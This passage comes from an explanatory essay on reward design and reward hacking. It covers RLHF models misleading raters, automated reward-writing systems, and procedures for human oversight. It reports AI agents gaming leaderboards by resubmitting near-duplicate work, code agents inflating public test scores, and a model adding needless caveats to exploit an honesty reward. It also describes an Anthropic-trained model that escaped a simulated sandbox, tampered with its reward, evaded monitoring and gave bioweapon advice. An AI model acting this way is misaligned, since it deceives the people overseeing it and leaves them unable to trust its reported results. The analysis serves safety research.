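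Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). While repeating the passage experiment, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The cause was in the code, which cut the passages so short during training that, by GPT-4o's assessment, about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received no passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it.

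Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model that could handle them, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the new model but went back to heavily shortened passages for the policy and none for the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the score no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up. The original paper's first author told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either, but Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help.

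The critique is convincing about the passage task, but it covers less than the original study. Chandna and colleagues retrained only the version that used general chatbot preferences and didn't repeat the human ratings. For programming, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but didn't run a corrected experiment. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

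The raters still made real mistakes, since they had the passages and often approved wrong answers anyway. But the experiment no longer convincingly shows that ordinary RLHF makes models so misleading. Some other evidence points that way. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to over 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

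### How experts write rewards

People also make mistakes earlier, when they write the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. The researchers then watched 30 people design a reward for a small grid game, giving each an hour. All had training or research experience in reinforcement learning, and most were graduate students.

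In the game, food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. It counts as hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and the aim is to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were close together but not when they were in opposite corners. Participants usually made this mistake because they judged how good each situation was by itself and didn't consider how the rewards would add up. At some point, 83% reasoned this way, and only about 30% mentioned accumulation.

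One participant set these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reasonable-looking ranking is to stay at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent becomes thirsty after one meal. The agent earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points on the walk there and 1 for the meal, then loses about 9 on the thirsty walk back, for a total of −5.3 over 19 steps. Staying at the water for those 19 steps earns 5.7.

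Participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 68% had earlier tried a reward that, with at least one standard algorithm, did much better than the one they submitted. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 over training with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

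A larger computer experiment suggests that this hazard is general. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did the task after training on them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07. An engineer who watches a policy succeed may therefore credit the reward function for a success that depends on the training settings. All this evidence comes from one simple game, though, with a known true score, which real projects often lack.

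### Measuring agreement with a person's ranking

Instead of judging a reward by the policy it produces, engineers can check whether it ranks rollouts as a person would. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure this with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of rollouts, and a program compares the same pairs by their total discounted reward. The coefficient is

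$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the two agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs that only the reward scores as equal, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that only the person considers equal. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it, provided that the rollouts in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

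In the paper's driving example, a safe trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A policy that crashes 10% of the time and otherwise drives safely averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer the parked car. The four options make six pairs, and the reward's ranking matches the person's on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The coefficient counts every disagreement equally, even though this one concerns a 10% chance of a crash, so an engineer should also look at which pairs disagree.

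Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose the better of two reward functions for the food-and-water game. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. They also reported a lower mental workload. The "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the game's true score, so the study shows that practitioners can use a correct ranking but leaves open whether people produce correct rankings themselves.

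The choice of rollouts matters too. If every box in the ranked rollouts lands label up, a reward that ignores labels can still get a perfect coefficient. The researchers recommend ranking rollouts that show clearly different behaviour, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their game, coefficients from 12 rollouts closely matched those from 1,200, but a 16-cell game has far fewer ways to go wrong than a warehouse.

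In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. One of the researchers had supplied the preferences by comparing 148 pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the coefficient, and in 20% when the designer had seen only the total rewards of the example clips. The size of this difference is very uncertain because one group had six people and the other had five. Designers still adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient, compared with 50 times without it. The researchers therefore then trained reward models directly on people's comparisons, which removes the manual tuning but still requires someone to compare the clips.

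## How far the cycle of designing, training and revising can be automated

The practitioners who designed rewards for a lunar lander changed the weights more than 40 times on average. Language models can now do much of that work. A program can write a reward, train a policy on it, inspect the result and write a better reward, but the bugs it can fix depend mostly on what it inspects.

### Revising a reward from its statistics

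Eureka, a system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues published in 2023, set the pattern. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt it with a newer language model to compare it with their own system. Its cycle has four steps:

1. A language model reads the task description and the simulator's code, and writes several candidate reward functions.
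2. A training program trains a policy on each candidate.
3. The system keeps the candidate whose policy does best.
4. The language model reads that candidate's success rate and the mean, minimum and maximum of each reward component, then writes new candidates.

On standard walking and object-handling tasks, Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by experts. But Eureka never shows the language model what the policy does. Suppose a humanoid robot has to push a package to a goal, and the reward rises as the package gets closer. Throwing the package gets it there sooner than pushing it, so the robot's statistics look slightly better and don't indicate that the reward needs revising. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the humanoid trained on Eureka's reward did throw the package.

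### Watching the rollouts

The Reward Design Agent (RDA) adds a vision-language model that looks at recorded attempts. In the package task, the humanoid must walk to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal. GPT-5 first splits the written instruction for this task into seven subtasks and writes eight candidate rewards, with components that correspond to the subtasks. The system trains a policy on each candidate and records three attempts. GPT-5 then looks at images from each attempt and the logged reward values, and scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 with a written explanation.

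A candidate's score is the average over its attempts and subtasks. In one published example, the humanoid earned full marks on two subtasks and half marks on the other five, for a score of 0.64. The system keeps the highest-scoring candidate, and GPT-5 may then reword one subtask before it revises the reward code. The cycle runs five times, which takes 240 to 360 GPU-hours in total for a humanoid task.

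In that example, the humanoid leaned its torso against the box and shoved it along with little use of its hands. GPT-5 concluded that the reward for moving the box outweighed the reward for hand contact. It reworded the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands, and multiplied the reward for forward motion by the lower of the two hands' contact scores:

$$r_{\text{forward}} = r_{\text{box speed}} \times \min(c_{\text{left}}, c_{\text{right}})$$

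A humanoid with contact scores of 0.9 and 0.1 now keeps only a tenth of its forward reward. Multiplying by the average of the two scores would have let it keep half.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four whole-body tasks for a humanoid. They measured success with the simulator's own check, and alignment with an AI judge that rated how well the behaviour followed the written instruction on a scale from 0 to 1.

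| Source of the reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Detailed reward by the benchmark's developers | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success check alone | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The two automated systems differ little on the short tabletop tasks, where there are fewer wrong ways to succeed. On the package task, RDA's success rate reached 1.0 within the first two rounds, while alignment was 0.30. A cycle that stopped at full success would have left the robot leaning. Later rounds raised alignment to 0.68.

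Most of RDA's improvement over Eureka came from analysing recorded attempts. Lee and colleagues started with Eureka and added RDA's features one at a time on two tasks, the package task and one in which a robot arm plugs in a charger. Starting each round from the best policy of the previous one gave an alignment of 0.35 and a success rate of 0.55. Adding the analysis of recorded attempts raised these to 0.82 and 0.83. Splitting the task into subtasks then raised the success rate to 1.0 but barely changed alignment.

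### One AI judge checking another

GPT-5 guided the revisions, and GPT-4.1 produced the alignment scores from five videos of each final policy. Lee and colleagues used a different model for the scoring to reduce bias. This helps because a search that keeps whichever of 40 candidates GPT-5 rates highest will favour candidates that GPT-5 overrates, and GPT-4.1 won't necessarily overrate the same ones. But both models come from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes. No person rated the videos for the main result, so it shows that the two models agree but not how far people would agree with either.

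Eureka had the higher success rate on the humanoid tasks, a measure that doesn't depend on a language model. But throwing a package counts as success and may be easier than pushing it, which weakens this as evidence against RDA. The scale of the alignment scores is also unclear. Lee and colleagues describe dividing ratings of 1 to 5 by 5, which can't produce a score below 0.2, yet they report several scores below that. If they instead subtracted 1 and divided by 4, RDA's average humanoid rating was 3.8 out of 5 and Eureka's was 2.9.

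A more serious problem is that GPT-5 is instructed to describe the behaviour from the images and then classify success using the values of the reward it is judging. An error in a reward component can therefore mislead it. The published code for hand contact has such an error. It measures how close each hand is to the centre of the box's rear face, and doesn't check whether the hand touches anything. A hand hovering 2 centimetres behind the centre scores 0.89, while a palm pressed flat against the box 15 centimetres to one side scores 0.46. A humanoid could push the box with its chest while holding both hands near the centre, and still score highly for hand contact. A program could catch this by comparing the component with the contacts that the physics simulator calculates.

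GPT-5 also added the requirement to use both hands when it split the instruction into subtasks, and made it stricter after watching the robot lean on the box. The instruction asks for contact, which leaning maintains. GPT-5 probably guessed the intent correctly, since Lee and colleagues wrote the instruction and describe the leaning as unintended. But a customer whose robot has delicate hands might prefer leaning. A system that revises its own subtasks can turn its guess about what someone wants into an explicit requirement that no one has agreed to.

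RDA also evaluates each policy from only three recorded attempts. If a fault occurs in 10% of attempts, it will be absent from all three 73% of the time.

### Where two other systems leave a person

Krafton AI's *Prompt-to-Policy* (2026) starts from a short request such as "do a backflip". Language models write both the reward and a program that judges the result, and a vision-language model judges the video separately. Another component combines the two verdicts. If the result is below a pass threshold (0.7 in the example configuration), a language model diagnoses the failure, rewrites the reward and adjusts the training settings. The person supplies the request and can watch the videos on a dashboard, but the cycle doesn't wait for approval. Since the reward and the judging program come from the same reading of the request, a misunderstanding can enter both. The video judge may catch the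 misunderstanding if it reads the request differently.

*AgenticRL* (Khan, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) trained drones to fly through gates, avoid obstacles and land. The system runs each trained policy in simulation and records measures such as collisions, landing error and distance from the planned path. GPT-5.5 turns these into a written diagnosis and revises the reward. The final policies succeeded in 93% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the task, and in 91% of real flights. Without the written diagnosis, simulated success was between 50% and 62%.

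People still did much of the design, choosing the measurements, observations, safety constraints and rules for ending an attempt. For path following, the starting prompt even specified the kind of distance formula and a strong penalty for collisions. GPT-5.5 learns about the flights through the chosen measurements, so the cycle can repair breaches of requirements that people have encoded. If nobody measures how close the drone flies to people, GPT-5.5's diagnosis won't cover it.

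### Loops that run for hours

AI agents now run similar cycles on research problems, making a change, measuring a score and keeping whatever improves it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested agents built on three frontier models as they tried to speed up programs for graphics processors and to improve algorithms. The researchers gave the agents a public set of tests and kept a second set of tasks hidden. On the graphics-processor benchmark, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the public score without any gain on the hidden tasks, compared with 46.8% on the algorithm benchmark.

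These figures include ordinary overfitting, where a legitimate improvement works only on the public tests. Neither overfitting nor hacking helps someone who wants faster code. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100, so a longer unattended run needs more outside checking. Asking the agents to criticise their own work lowered the rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some graphics-processor experiments. It had no consistent benefit on the algorithm benchmark, and in some settings it made hacking more common.

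A loop that checks only its score can miss even an execution fault. An article from O'Reilly describes an agent that ran 40 training experiments overnight. A linter, a program that tidies code, was changing one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 each time the agent saved the file. The results stayed plausible, and the agent kept proposing experiments. The person who set up the run found the cause by reading the logs, after losing about four hours of computing. A three-line check before each experiment that the file hadn't changed would have caught the fault.

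Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team studies automated research, describes three such runs in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study!* (August 2026). In each, four to six Claude agents worked for up to about 16 hours and submitted results to a leaderboard. One task was to gather evidence for a blog post, which AI judges scored. The agents soon noticed that the scores were noisy and began resubmitting the same text, hoping for a lucky score.

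Resubmitting an unchanged post can raise an agent's score because the leaderboard keeps each agent's best result. Scores on one part of the judging ranged from 3.0 to 7.33. If an unchanged post is equally likely to score anywhere in that range, it averages about 5.2, but the best of ten submissions averages 6.9. A program can stop this particular trick by giving identical submissions the same score. Arcadia Impact instead asked the agents to try new ideas, changed the scoring weights and supplied a researcher's own draft. Each time, the agents went back to resubmitting, in keeping with their original instruction to maximise the score.

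The people reading the results also missed problems. In another run, a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had done valuable work. Arcadia Impact periodically copied the agents' conversations and asked the copies about their goals. It found that one agent had submitted more than ten near-duplicates to exploit noise in the score. An agent could lie in such an interview, but this one described its strategy openly.

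In the most successful run, the metric was broken, because the agents' first attempts already reached the maximum score. Their task was to plant hidden behaviour in a model and make that behaviour survive further training. They designed harder tests for themselves and found a method that worked. When Arcadia Impact repeated the run with one fewer agent, the agents acted in much the same way. They could evidently work out what the researchers wanted, and did so once they could not raise their score any further. This is encouraging for automation, but it comes from a single task.

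In the November figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs. A monitoring task can succeed when the agent correctly reports a crash or a falling curve, so this figure doesn't measure the share of reward bugs caught. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same study, gives a success rate of 29% for building training and evaluation environments, the work in which someone decides what earns reward. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

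### What a missed bug can cost

A reward bug can do harm beyond the task where it occurs. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model they had deliberately trained on faulty environments. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), they chose 80 real environments that models had hacked during earlier training or that reviewers had found hackable. They trained a Claude Opus-class model on these, then tested it in simulations where another language model supplied the results of its actions.

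The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated computer systems, both internal and external. It would also tamper with its own reward, give advice on making biological weapons when a grader favored it, and evade monitoring to cheat. The researchers ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model before this training and on several public models, and none misbehaved as much.

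The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that the model did no worse than the ordinary one on alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help a normal user plan a terrorist attack, although telling it that a grader would score its answer could make it comply. The experiment was extreme because every added environment was faulty, whereas faulty environments make up a smaller part of the mix in ordinary training. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged over 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

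Finding a bug late can waste training time even when nothing dangerous happens. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. Correcting the reward would not by itself have removed these habits, so Anthropic restarted from a copy saved before the model learned them.

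Environments need to be checked during training as well as before it. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trained organisations of AI agents, audited its environments beforehand and still made 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run. One environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct fix in the project's version history. The agents became better at finding such leaks as training went on. A program can search for many of them, since in almost any task the answer should not be available in the sandbox.

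### Whether AI judges will close the cycle

Anthropic's experience supports the prediction that AI judges will soon take over inspection. Its automated monitors correctly flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms. The company was also producing environments faster than people could review them. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed by themselves rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Experienced practitioners often write faulty rewards for a 16-cell game, so requiring a person to approve every change could easily make the results worse.

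Automated inspection has missed important cases too. Anthropic used AI agents to search for tests in which its models had unexpectedly reached the internet. The agents overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a further incident, and staff came across them later while preparing material for METR. More accurate judges would presumably make fewer such mistakes, so this argument applies to current systems.

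People will always be needed in the cycle because even a perfect judge can lack information about what the customer wants, as with the two warehouse companies. However, this justifies less human work than supporters of the argument sometimes suggest. Someone with authority has to answer whenever the files leave an important choice open, but that person doesn't have to read reward code or watch thousands of rollouts.

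The two positions compete mainly over stated requirements. If an AI judge's labels match people's on a few hundred rollouts from the same task, including examples of each important failure, a developer can reasonably use the judge to enforce the written instructions and have people check a sample. Without such a comparison, a high score from the judge is weak grounds for leaving the judge unsupervised. None of the reward-writing papers above reports this comparison for its own judge.

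### A procedure for the warehouse robot

The robot in the earlier example has to carry a box to a packing table and set it down label up. Before the first run, a manager approves the written task and reviews the existing checks. The knock counter came from an earlier project, so someone has to confirm that knocks matter here, set a limit and choose a range for the penalty. The program that revises the reward can't edit the written task, these checks or the AI judges' instructions.

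| Bug | Example | What the program may do |
|---|---|---|
| Execution fault | The time penalty adds to the reward | Correct the code, test it on an example worked out by hand and retrain |
| Breach of an encoded requirement | The robot throws the box | Add a penalty for knocks within the approved range and retrain |
| Breach of a stated requirement | The label faces down | Draft a new check and try it in a trial run, then ask for approval |
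| Breach of an unstated requirement | The robot sweeps packed orders onto the floor | Stop the run and ask what the company wants |

A person reviews any reward term that measures something new before the program adds it. Suppose the program detects upside-down labels and proposes 2 extra points when the label is visible to the overhead camera at the end of an attempt. The program shows the manager a few attempts that would earn the points and a few that wouldn't, choosing borderline cases where it can, so the manager doesn't need to read the code. In one attempt, the box lies tilted against another box but still earns the points because its label is just visible. The manager rejects the term, and the program proposes one that uses the box's angle in the simulator.

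The program also calls a person when it finds new behaviour, even if the reward is rising and no judge objects. After each round, it compares the latest rollouts with earlier ones, as the detector in the CHERRL experiments did. It finds that the robot touches objects other than its own box in 30% of attempts, up from 2%. The manager watches three clips, sees the robot sweeping orders onto the floor, and answers that it must leave packed orders where they are. The program adds that sentence to the written task and drafts a check for it, and the manager approves both. Training then restarts from a copy of the policy saved before the sweeping began. Continuing from the best previous policy, as RDA does, would save time but could carry the habit over.

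Many of these alerts will be about harmless behaviour, such as a new way of gripping the box. The manager can dismiss them with a written reason, and a colleague reviews some of the dismissals, because Anthropic's reviewers made some wrong dismissals.

The third event is a disagreement between judges. Two AI judges from different developers assess a sample of rollouts against the written task, without seeing the reward values. A person reviews any rollout on which the judges disagree with each other or with the simulator's success check. Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad rollouts. Both would accept only 1% of bad rollouts if their mistakes were independent, but about 5% if half of each judge's mistakes came from a shared blind spot. A person therefore also watches a random sample of the rollouts that both judges accepted and records how often the judges were wrong.

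Before release, someone who didn't work on the reward watches high-scoring, unusual and random rollouts of the final policy, with enough random ones to detect a fault rate higher than the company can tolerate. The reviewer also sees every requirement the program or the manager added, and can refuse the release. If the second company wants the same robot, it can reuse the corrected code and the label check, but its manager still has to decide whether the knock limit suits its boxes and what the robot should do with the boxes on the table.
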